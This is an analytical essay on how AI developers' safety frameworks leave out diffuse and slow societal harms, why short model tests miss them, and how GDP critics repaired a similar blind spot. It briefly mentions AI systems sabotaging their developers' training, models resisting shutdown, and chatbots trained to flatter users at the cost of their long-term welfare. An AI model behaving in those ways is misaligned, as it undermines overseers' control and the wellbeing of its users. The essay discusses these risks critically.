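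Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium levels, leaving only High and Critical. OpenAI said it did so because the lower levels had played no part in its actual work. Mowshowitz thought they had still been useful as a scale for comparing models. The early growth of a gradual harm would show up in those lower levels. Under the new version, a model can go from slightly to moderately persuasive without crossing a threshold, and nobody has to report the change.

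In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Two leading developers came to opposite conclusions about much the same risk in the same year, which suggests that the choice of categories depends a good deal on judgement.

### The "single incident" test

The laws use different definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on the Californian and EU rules, defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These criteria come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

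If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users gave slightly poor financial advice that lost each user $1 over a year, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, which is above the limit. But the loss would come from at least 1.2 billion separate conversations, so there would be no single incident and the test would not be met. If a faulty payment system instead wrongly charged each of those users $1 in one afternoon, the same people would lose the same total, but a lawyer could reasonably call it a single incident.

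The same applies to deaths. If a chatbot contributed to 51 deaths in a year among those 1.2 billion users, in 51 unconnected conversations, the rate would be about one death per 23.5 million users. The total would exceed the limit, but again the deaths would not come from a single incident.

The Preparedness Framework has no such condition, but its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is at least 200 times the Californian figure. The same 1.2 billion users would have to lose about $167 each to reach it. A diffuse harm can therefore be too scattered to count under the Californian law and too small to count under the framework.

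OpenAI introduces the single-incident test with the word "including", so the test is only part of its definition of systemic risk, and the company could count other severe harms. It also makes sense for a law to refer to incidents, because a reporting procedure needs an event to start it. When OpenAI learns of a possible safety incident, it investigates the cause and extent, then works out whether it has to report the incident to the authorities and by what deadline. A gradual loss of trust in online sources would have no such starting event, so the time limit for reporting would never start.

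Companies also influenced these legal definitions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If that is right, a few developers' choices about which worst cases to consider have helped determine what regulators require of other developers.

### Manipulation and the EU's four risks

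OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts all four systemic risks from the EU Code of Practice: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through influence operations or election interference.

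The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, provided that they come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. Under the Code, developers must always assess the four named risks and look for others that fit the definition. Slow damage to society, which California's single-incident test excludes, can therefore qualify, but developers test for it only if they identify it as a systemic risk. OpenAI currently lists only the four named risks.

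The Code brought manipulation back into one of OpenAI's frameworks 13 months after the company had dropped persuasion from the other, but it did not bring back a threshold. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation and says its approach is at an early stage. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than tests before release.

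That argument has some merit. A model's ability to write a persuasive post is the same whether someone publishes twenty posts or twenty million, and OpenAI can learn which is happening only through monitoring. It can also use monitoring to catch a campaign while the campaign is still small.

A company that monitors its own service can see accounts and messages, but not what readers come to believe. It can catch an organised campaign because the people running it have to use the service repeatedly. It is much less likely to catch a gradual change in opinion that comes from ordinary conversations, with no one directing it. Such a change might not count as manipulation under OpenAI's definition, which refers to strategic distortion. Experiments lasting weeks or longer would be needed to test whether conversations with a chatbot shift people's views over time. Monitoring after release also cannot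 inform the decision to release a model, although it could inform the next release decision.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The other two leading American developers also limit their frameworks to extreme harms. The latest versions appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

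| Framework | Harms it is meant for | Areas with thresholds or tiers | Manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Dropped in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control | Listed, but without tiers |
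| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Not among the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Severe risks from highly capable models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber attacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Has a threshold |

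Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and deals with California's definition in a separate document. One threshold in its policy covers a kind of delayed harm. It applies to AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by interfering with how a company trains its next models, and so make a global catastrophe much more likely, even if it came years later. This harm qualifies because the sabotage would raise the odds irreversibly. OpenAI reasons similarly about self-improvement, so delay alone doesn't keep a harm out of these frameworks. The frameworks leave out harms that build up through many small, individually reversible steps.

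Google DeepMind has gone furthest in testing for manipulation. A spokesperson told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new manipulation evaluations with human participants, so part of this work is at the human interaction layer. These evaluations would be a good reason to doubt OpenAI's position if it were that nobody can usefully test for manipulation before release.

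Even so, Google DeepMind's threshold is narrow. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as a "threat actor" using a model to cause harm. There is no threat actor when a chatbot slowly makes its users more extreme without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind (2026) also separates manipulation, which exploits people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from beneficial persuasion, which relies on facts and evidence. This distinction is sensible for judging one conversation, but it would miss a loss of variety in public opinion if a billion people received the same well-argued answer.

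Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a second, lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Thresholds like these could bring smaller or more gradual harms into a framework. So far, Google DeepMind has set these lower thresholds for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. A model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk under the framework.

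In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The plans it announced in August concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of its research systems, not slow or societal harm.

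### Whether slow harms can wait

The companies can reasonably defend their narrow rules on the grounds that testing before release is most valuable for harms that nobody can undo afterwards. A developer can change a chatbot that is making some users dependent on it, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous pathogen that its model helped someone carry out. OpenAI did something like the former in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that the company created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health at the same time, and reported the results among its baseline safety evaluations.

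All three companies also say that their frameworks are only part of their safety work. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's wider practices. There is a good argument for this division. A framework with thirty categories would probably have weaker rules for each, and blocking a release is poorly suited to many slow harms. For example, if OpenAI had held back Astra for six months to protect radiologists' skills, hospitals would have kept using the models they already had.

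This defence depends on somebody noticing the slow harm, though, and the fifth criterion covers only whether a remedy is feasible, not whether anyone is checking if one is needed. "Other safety work" is also uneven. Emotional reliance has a test of the model's replies, although the test does not follow any users. For loss of professional skill or of trust in online sources, the frameworks do not specify a measurement, a person responsible for it, or a result that would lead the company to act.

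Some slow harms also become harder to reverse the longer they go on. After ten years of using AI to read scans, a hospital can still retrain its radiologists. After thirty, most of those who learned to read scans without AI will have retired, and there may be too few left to teach the others. The harm might then meet the fifth criterion, because it would no longer have a feasible remedy, but it would be too late for a test before the next release to prevent it.

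OpenAI could answer much of this objection without blocking any releases. It already reviews its Research Categories periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the framework based on those reviews. When the company leaves out a harm because people can correct it later, it could also state who is measuring that harm and what result would make it reconsider. Hospitals, schools or statistical agencies would often have to provide the measurements, since OpenAI can't see most of these harms in its own data.

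## Why short tests of a single model miss these harms

Loss of professional skill probably fails OpenAI's measurability criterion because no test of a model closely tracks it. Many diffuse, slow and societal harms have the same problem, which has at least six causes. Removing one cause often leaves the others in place.

### Harmless answers that add up

Most safety tests score one answer or one conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five practical questions a day, such as how to cook a dish or word an email, or 1,825 a year. If they would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague one in ten of these, they now have about 180 fewer conversations a year. A grader could read all 1,825 answers and find nothing wrong, because the harm, if it is one, is the loss of those conversations.

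There is some evidence that AI use can displace contact with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Most people in the study used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company, but the two-week group still became slightly less lonely than 319 others who gave up AI for only one day. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI, although only 7.7% of the written comments mentioned turning to people for help they would have sought from AI.

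The same thing can happen with more worrying subjects. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, contrast a user who refers to depressive thoughts in a single session with one whose references form a trend over many sessions. Suppose someone mentions feeling hopeless once in January, three times in February and ten times in March, and the chatbot always replies kindly and suggests seeing a doctor. Every reply would pass most rules, but only someone who compares the sessions can see that the person is getting worse.

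An evaluator can lengthen the test, for example by simulating a user over fifty sessions and grading the whole series, but the grading rule is hard to write. A company can base a rule for single replies on its own policies. But to say how many requests for reassurance in a month are too many, it needs to know what happens to people who make that many, and it can't learn that from a simulated user.

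### Harms that appear after the model has gone

If a harm takes three years to appear and a developer replaces its model every six months, a typical user will have used six models by then. Researchers would struggle to tell which of them caused the harm, and the developer would already have decided to release all six. This pace is realistic. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark from July, tested GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI had released two successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra.

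Researchers can keep everyone in a study on one version of a model, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. This works for a month, but over three years it would mean asking people to use an obsolete chatbot while their friends use a much better one. Many would presumably use the better one anyway or drop out.

How much model turnover matters depends on what causes the harm. If radiologists lose skill because a machine reads the scans, a study of old models is still informative about new ones. But a study of harm caused by one model's tendency to flatter its users is mostly out of date by the time it is published.

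A short experiment may also fail to measure the effect of long use. The easiest experiment to run on an established technology is to have existing users stop. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a girl who has used social media heavily from a young age and now constantly compares herself with others. Three weeks without social media may do little to change that habit.

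Suppose years of chatbot use have raised someone's loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average.) If two weeks without the chatbot reverse a third of that, a trial will show an effect of 0.1 and miss the other 0.2. A short trial can also exaggerate the benefits of quitting because, as Felton notes, they may wear off.

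Measuring again even a few weeks later can change a study's result. At the end of their two-week experiment, Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's sense of competence or autonomy, but they did find one when they asked again two weeks later. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up, so the change may partly reflect who replied. If the change is real, a study that ended with the experiment would have missed it.

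### How many people a small effect requires

Small changes spread over many people are expensive to detect, and the required sample follows from a short calculation.

Suppose that researchers assign *n* people at random to use a chatbot and another *n* to do without, then measure everyone's loneliness once. Let *d* be the true effect in standard deviations. The two group averages will differ somewhat by chance, and the typical size of that chance difference (its standard error) is √(2/*n*). Researchers usually call a result significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real effect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, they need the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors above that bar:

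d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 180 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many participants. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is too small to matter for any one person, but it can matter across a large population. Suppose loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, and doctors worry about anyone more than two standard deviations above the current average. Raising everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations would increase the share of people above that threshold from 2.28% to 2.39%. Among 1.2 billion users, that is about 1.3 million more people.

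Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of at least 0.3, but the effect on loneliness was about 0.10. By the simple formula, they would have needed 3,200 people to detect an effect that small, and they had 625. They partly made up for the small sample by measuring people repeatedly and comparing each person with their own starting point, which removes much of the variation between people. Judging by the precision of their result, this helped as much as having two or three times as many participants.

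They were also somewhat lucky to get a significant result. Their p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, was 0.028, so a slightly smaller estimate would not have been significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter limit of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which the loneliness result does not meet. With that limit, the 16 in the formula becomes about 27, and detecting an effect of 0.02 requires about 67,000 people per group.

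A trial with 40,000 people per group is possible. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, the participants would cost about $5.2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Recruitment would be harder for outsiders. The team screened 7,900 people to get 625, and at that rate a trial of 80,000 would require screening about a million.

Spending more on a trial does not remove every source of error, however. In the same study, 85.9% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the others. If the extra dropouts were on average 0.2 standard deviations less lonely than the people who stayed, their absence would shift the comparison by nearly 0.03, which is more than the whole effect in the last row of the table. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who left. A larger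 sample reduces chance variation but not this kind of error, so ordinary trials probably cannot detect effects below a certain size, whatever their budget.

### When non-users suffer the same loss

A trial can be large, long and well run and still find nothing, if the harm falls equally on both groups.

Suppose that people's trust in the news averages 70 on a scale of 100. Cheap AI-written articles then flood the web and lower everyone's trust to 60, including that of people who have never used a chatbot. Using one makes no further difference. A person's trust then depends only on what everybody else does:

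| | Nobody else uses AI | Everybody else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person who does not use AI | 70 | 60 |
| A person who uses AI | 70 | 60 |

Suppose researchers recruit 80,000 chatbot users and ask a random half to stop for a year. Everybody else still uses AI, so both groups score 60 on trust and the researchers find no effect. The true effect of society's adopting AI is a 10-point loss, because trust would be 70 if society had not adopted it. Recruiting more people would only make the estimate of zero more precise. If using a chatbot also lowered the user's own trust by one point, the researchers would find a 1-point effect when the full loss was 11, and they might well report that AI's effect on trust is real but tiny.

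Short tests of a single model assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and for these harms that assumption fails. Statisticians call it "no interference", and it is part of the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA). Felton separates the effect of a local intervention, in which one person stops and everybody else carries on, from that of a global one, in which everybody stops. He illustrates the difference with a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one resident quits, the others' smoke still harms them, so the benefit of one person quitting is a poor guide to what would happen if the whole building quit.

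Strictly speaking, the researchers in the example have not made a statistical error. Participants scattered across a country hardly affect each other, and the trial correctly estimates what one person gains by stopping, which is nothing. That is useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. The mistake lies in taking it as an estimate of what AI has done to trust in the news. Felton argues that critics make this mistake when they cite small effects in social media trials as evidence that social media did not cause the decline in teenagers' mental health. (He doesn't claim that it did.)

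Spillover can also pass through the AI system itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a platform whose recommender learns from the pooled behaviour of all its users. Changing what some users watch can therefore alter what the comparison group sees and make the two groups more alike. The same could happen in a test of a chatbot that its developer keeps training on user feedback.

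The size and even the direction of these effects are hard to predict. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the people who gave up AI could ask their friends for help, but most of those friends presumably still had AI, so they had less reason to ask for anything in return. If everyone gave it up, friends would ask each other for help and loneliness might fall further, but people might also get tired of being asked. Felton suggests that experiments that assign whole groups, such as schools, could get closer to the effects of mass adoption, including of generative AI.

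### From a pass rate to a harm

Evaluators rarely observe harm, so they measure a proxy for it. Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks and found that most report little beyond a pass or fail rate. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. For example, an evaluator who cares about violence in society writes requests for violent content and records how many the model refuses, which produces a score two steps removed from any violence.

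Their proposal to weight failure rates by real use comes down to one multiplication, in which prevalence is the share of all requests that are of a given type:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

If one request in 1,000 is of a certain type, and a model refuses 95% of those, it will give a harmful answer to 5 in every 100,000 requests overall.

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They take refusal rates from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and prevalence from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million real conversations with a public chatbot. Redoing the multiplication shows that their published results contain an error. The last two columns give the number of harmful answers per 100,000 requests.

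| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | As published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 1.5 × 10⁻³, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 9.0 × 10⁻³. In the published figures, violent answers are almost ten times as frequent as sexual ones, but in the recalculation sexual answers are more frequent.

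The likely cause is in the paper's appendix, which gives refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. Yu and colleagues seem to have swapped the refusal rates and results of these two categories in the main table but left the prevalences in place. With the appendix's rates, sexual content comes to 1,150 per 100,000 and violence to 120. Their main argument still holds, and even looks slightly stronger with the corrected figures. Although all four refusal rates lie between 0.8 and 1, how often users would get a harmful answer differs roughly a thousandfold across the categories.

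The inputs are rough. *WildChat* warns that its chatbot's anonymity may have attracted more toxic use than usual. The refusal rate counts only full refusals, so the formula treats an evasive half-answer as harmful. The models have also changed. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 for refusing to depict violence and for refusing adult content. With a refusal rate of 1, the formula gives zero harmful answers however many people use the model. But each of the benchmark's narrowest categories has only eight prompts, and a model that complied with 10% of such requests would still have a 43% chance of refusing all eight.

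Even a perfect estimate of frequency would measure exposure, not harm. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one has received a "harmful answer" by this definition but is very likely fine, while someone who asks about suicide methods and gets an answer may die. In the corrected figures, sexual content is about 1,000 times as frequent as self-harm content, so self-harm is the bigger problem if the average self-harm answer does more than 1,000 times as much damage. Yu and colleagues therefore propose also multiplying by severity. They note that harm may not grow in proportion to exposure, because some risks, such as extremism, can spread from person to person.

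Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health illustrates how a pass rate can leave out the severity of harm and the number of people exposed to it. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. After adding severity and estimates of how many teenagers use each service, Yu and colleagues put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mainly because they assumed that the OpenAI model reaches 59% of these teenagers and the Anthropic model 3%. They present this figure as a guide to priorities, not a count of people harmed.

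A more basic limitation for diffuse and societal harms is that the formula only counts requests the model ought to refuse. A student who wants help with an essay and a radiologist who uploads a scan are not making harmful requests, so the formula gives zero for both, even if essays become more alike and radiologists lose their skill. Weighting refusal rates by real use is a clear improvement for measuring harms from answers the model should not give, but it leaves out harms that build up from good answers to ordinary requests.

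### When users like what harms them

Some tests reward a harm instead of missing it. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between two answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that this method rests on the assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a good proxy for what will benefit them over time. They call the resulting neglect of long-term effects "alignment myopia".

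Students might rate a chatbot 9 out of 10 when it solves their homework and 6 when it only gives hints. In an exam without the chatbot, the same students might score 60 after a term of solutions and 75 after a term of hints. A developer who trains on the ratings would end up with a chatbot that solves the homework. If the developer also evaluated the model with similar ratings, this would look like progress, because the ratings don't measure how much students learn.

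Denton and colleagues compare an immediate benefit with a possible long-term harm in four areas of life. Offloading mental work to AI saves effort but may weaken critical thinking. An endlessly agreeable AI companion relieves loneliness but may make other people seem like hard work. Emotional support on demand can turn into dependence, and a person who always asks a chatbot for guidance may come to trust their own judgement less. Their evidence includes a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

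They describe model behaviour as one influence among many on these harms, and say that training for immediate satisfaction can enable the risks or make them worse. That caveat matters because the paper synthesises other people's research and does not test how much of the harm comes from preference training. They also cite some research with contrary findings, including evidence that carefully designed AI tutoring supports learning.

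Different training might not fix the harm in the loneliness study. People who would otherwise have asked a relative for a recipe asked ChatGPT, and even a model trained perfectly to protect their long-term welfare would have displaced that conversation by giving them the recipe. The model could suggest calling the relative instead, but most people would find this annoying. In the homework example, however, the developer could train the model to give hints.

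Choosing a longer-term target is also risky. Denton and colleagues recall that platforms first optimized recommender systems for clicks and views, and later for "long-term value". In practice, this mostly meant whether users kept coming back, which people who are hooked also do. A better target would have to include something about how users' lives are going, and somebody would have to decide what counts as going well. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they want risks paternalism.

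### Which of these problems better tests could fix

Evaluators could largely deal with two of these problems by improving the tests they already run. They can grade a whole series of sessions instead of single replies, and weight failures by severity and by how often the situation occurs in real use. Developers are best placed to do both because they have the usage data.

Relying on short-term approval is only partly a testing problem. A developer can stop treating immediate ratings as the measure of quality, and can check whether a model gives hints when a student needs practice. But finding out which popular behaviours leave people worse off later requires a study of users over time, as does detecting any other harm that takes years to appear.

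Measuring small effects requires the same kind of trial with many more people, but this only works until the effect is smaller than the bias from participants dropping out and other sources. Measuring spillover instead requires comparing whole schools, towns or countries that have more AI with those that have less.

Developers can also use longer studies to design short tests. If a three-year study found that students keep their skills when they get hints but lose them when they get solutions, a developer could measure within an hour how often each new model gives hints rather than solutions. That would not work for the news example, because readers lost trust due to the volume of AI-written articles, which a test of any single model's answers would not measure.

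## What critics of GDP found it leaves out and how they tried to repair it

For about ninety years, economists have argued over what is missing from a much older measure, gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up what an economy produces in a year. Critics object that it ignores unpaid work, pollution and the using up of natural resources, and they have tried several ways to repair it. (Older American sources use gross national product, or GNP, which counts what a country's residents produce wherever they produce it. The difference hardly matters for this dispute.)

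### How statisticians build GDP

To calculate GDP, statisticians decide what counts as production, and most of what they include is for sale. They weight each product by its market price and add everything into one total, so a $30,000 car counts as much as 10,000 loaves of bread at $3 each. They count what the economy produces over a year, not what it owns at the end of the year.

GDP must not count the same thing twice. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5. The sales come to $8, but that figure includes the wheat three times. Statisticians count only the $5 that the final buyer pays. They get the same answer by adding up each firm's value added, which is the value of its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The farmer adds $1, the miller $1 and the baker $3.

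The boundary has exceptions. Homeowners pay no rent, but statisticians estimate what the homes would rent for and count that amount in GDP, which would otherwise fall whenever a tenant bought their home.

During the Depression, US policymakers had no reliable figure for how far the economy had shrunk. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, directed an early official estimate for the US Senate, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He left out unpaid work within families because he saw it as part of family life and not of "the specifically business life of the nation". In passages quoted in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, he also warned that people would take a 30% fall in national income to mean a 30% fall in welfare, or assume that a country with twice the income was twice as well off. He wrote that such claims could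 be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

### What the choices leave out

GDP excludes unpaid work. Suppose two parents who look after their own children start looking after each other's instead, and each pays the other $20,000 a year. GDP rises by $40,000, although they do no more childcare than before.

GDP leaves out pollution because it is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and has no price. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) gives the example of a power station whose smoke damages a neighbouring berry crop. GDP includes this loss because the farmers sell fewer berries, but it appears as a smaller berry industry and not as a cost of electricity. If the smoke damages people's lungs instead, the loss doesn't appear at all, because health has no market price.

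Because of the same boundary, GDP counts spending to undo damage as a gain. If people with damaged lungs buy $1 million of inhalers, GDP includes the inhalers. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi, who led a commission on economic measurement for the French government, similarly noted in their 2009 report that traffic jams can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. Critics sometimes overstate this effect, since total GDP may barely change if the people who make inhalers would otherwise have made bicycles. But even then, GDP would not show that a society making inhalers to regain its health is worse off than a healthy one making bicycles.

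GDP measures a yearly flow, so it also leaves out the depletion of assets. A country that pumps and sells $10 billion of oil adds most of that sum to its GDP, with no deduction for the oil it no longer has. Social assets can run down in the same way. If a company stops training apprentices, it can move its experienced staff from teaching to paid work, which raises output this year. The lost skills affect GDP only later, when output suffers.

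A single total cannot show how income is distributed. If ten people earn $50,000 each, their total income is $500,000. It is still $500,000 if one of them earns $320,000 and the other nine earn $20,000 each. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi recommended paying more attention to households' income, consumption and wealth, and to how unequally these are distributed.

### Adding and subtracting what is missing

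One repair is to keep a single total and adjust it, as Nordhaus and Tobin did for the United States in *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972). Their adjustments for 1965, in billions of dollars at 1958 prices, were as follows.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross national product | 617.8 |
| Wear on buildings and equipment, by the official estimate | −54.7 |
| Spending that is only a means to something else | −94.1 |
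| Value of leisure | +626.9 |
| Value of unpaid work | +295.4 |
| Drawbacks of city life | −34.6 |
| Services of public and private capital, such as roads and household appliances | +78.9 |
| Further wear on capital, including people's education and health | −92.7 |
| Investment needed to keep up with growth | −101.8 |
| Welfare that the economy could sustain | 1,241.1 |

Nordhaus and Tobin called some of the spending in the third row, including commuting, policing and defence, "regrettable". US defence spending rose from $0.5 billion to $50 billion between 1929 and 1965, and they thought it obvious that Americans had not become a hundred times more secure.

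Nordhaus and Tobin used wages to price the drawbacks of city life. They treated part of the higher pay in crowded places as compensation for noise, dirt and congestion. This was their only allowance for pollution.

Between 1929 and 1965, the conventional measure of net output per person rose by 88%, while their preferred measure of welfare rose by 43%. They concluded that growth had been slower than the official figures suggested but was not a myth.

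The result depends heavily on how they valued leisure, the largest item in the calculation. Their preferred version assumes that technology made unpaid work more productive between 1929 and 1965 but did not change the value of an hour of leisure. If technology had improved neither, welfare would have risen by only 19%. If it had improved both, welfare would have risen by 126%, faster than conventional output. The data therefore could not show whether GNP had overstated or understated progress, because that depended on whether technology such as television had made an hour of leisure more valuable.

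Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, adjusted the total in a more principled way. They imagine a person who will live a random life in some country, without knowing whether it will be rich or poor, long or short. Then they ask what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In their simplest version, the value of a random life is:

life expectancy × (a constant + log of average consumption + value of leisure − ½ × variance of log consumption)

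The constant represents the value of being alive at all. The logarithm makes an extra dollar matter more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the formula subtracts a term for inequality.

In 2005, France's GDP per person was 67% of the American level and its consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 for Americans, and had less inequality. The table converts Jones and Klenow's results from logarithms into multipliers.

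| France compared with the United States | Multiplier | Result (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | | 67 |
| Smaller share of GDP goes to consumption | 0.86 | 58 |
| Longer lives | 1.17 | 67 |
| More leisure | 1.09 | 73 |
| Less unequal consumption | 1.11 | 81 |
| Less unequal working hours | 1.13 | 92 |

(Consumption is 58 here and not 60 because Jones and Klenow adjust for the ages of the population.)

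GDP per person is still a good guide to which countries are better off. Across 13 countries, its correlation with the welfare measure was 0.98, partly because incomes differ so much. The richest country in the sample was more than 64 times as rich as the poorest. But the typical gap between a country's welfare and its GDP per person, both relative to the United States, was about 35%.

Jones and Klenow don't directly choose a weight for each component, but they have to choose a value for life. They assume that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. With $5 million, the typical gap falls to 30%, and with $7 million it rises to 40%. For very poor countries, it matters much more whose living standards they use to value the years of life that people there lose. With Malawian living standards, Americans are 106 times as well off as Malawians, and with American living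 standards, they are 796 times as well off.

Jones and Klenow found that welfare grew by 3.1% a year and income by 2.1% across seven countries from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, whereas Nordhaus and Tobin had found that welfare grew more slowly than output. The studies cover different countries and periods, but they also measure welfare differently. Jones and Klenow count longer lives, which explain most of the extra growth in welfare, and Nordhaus and Tobin do not. Neither study can establish whether GDP overstates progress in general, because the answer depends on what the welfare measure includes. Jones and Klenow's measure still leaves out the direct benefits of a clean environment, public safety and political freedom.

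### Counting wealth

Norway ranks lower on Jones and Klenow's measure than on income, because Norwegians consume an unusually small share of what they earn. The country saves to spread its oil money over future years. Because the measure covers only how well people live this year, a country that saves more gets a lower score.

Wealth accounts deal with this by measuring what a country owns, such as factories, skills, forests and oil. Statisticians estimate how much there is of each asset and what a unit is worth, using a shadow price (an estimated money value) for anything without a market price. They add up the values and repeat the exercise later. If wealth per person has fallen, the country has been consuming part of its capital.

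Suppose a country extracts $10 billion of oil, then spends $7 billion of the proceeds on consumption and $3 billion on building schools. If nothing else changes, its wealth falls by $7 billion, though its GDP looks healthy. If it had consumed $1 billion and invested $9 billion, its wealth would have fallen by only $1 billion.

The main objection to wealth accounts is that adding assets together assumes they can replace one another. In the example, $3 billion of schools makes up for $3 billion of oil. That seems reasonable, since educated people can find other sources of energy, but it seems less reasonable for a stable climate or the last population of a species. Nordhaus and Tobin thought this was the main dispute between economists and environmentalists, because environmentalists tacitly assume that natural resources have no substitutes. Nordhaus and Tobin's own estimates suggested that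 industry could quite easily find substitutes for resources that people buy and sell, such as minerals. They worried more about resources that are free to use, such as clean air, and wrote that economics alone could offer very little insight into global ecological catastrophes.

### Putting a price on air pollution

Satellite accounts are tables that statisticians keep beside GDP, using the same industry categories and usually the same money units, without changing GDP. They suit disputed estimates because statisticians can publish the ordinary figures without first agreeing on a shadow price. They can still be politically difficult. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis developed environmental satellite accounts in 1994, but according to Muller and colleagues, Congress derailed the effort.

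Muller and colleagues worked out how such an account could cover air pollution, and calculated it for every American industry in 2002. They started with the Environmental Protection Agency's emissions inventory, which covers six pollutants from 10,000 sources. A source can be a single power station or all the vehicles in a county.

A model of wind and chemistry then estimates where the pollution goes and what it turns into. Sulphur dioxide, for example, forms fine particles that can do more harm than the gas itself. The model produces an estimate of the annual average concentration of each pollutant in each county.

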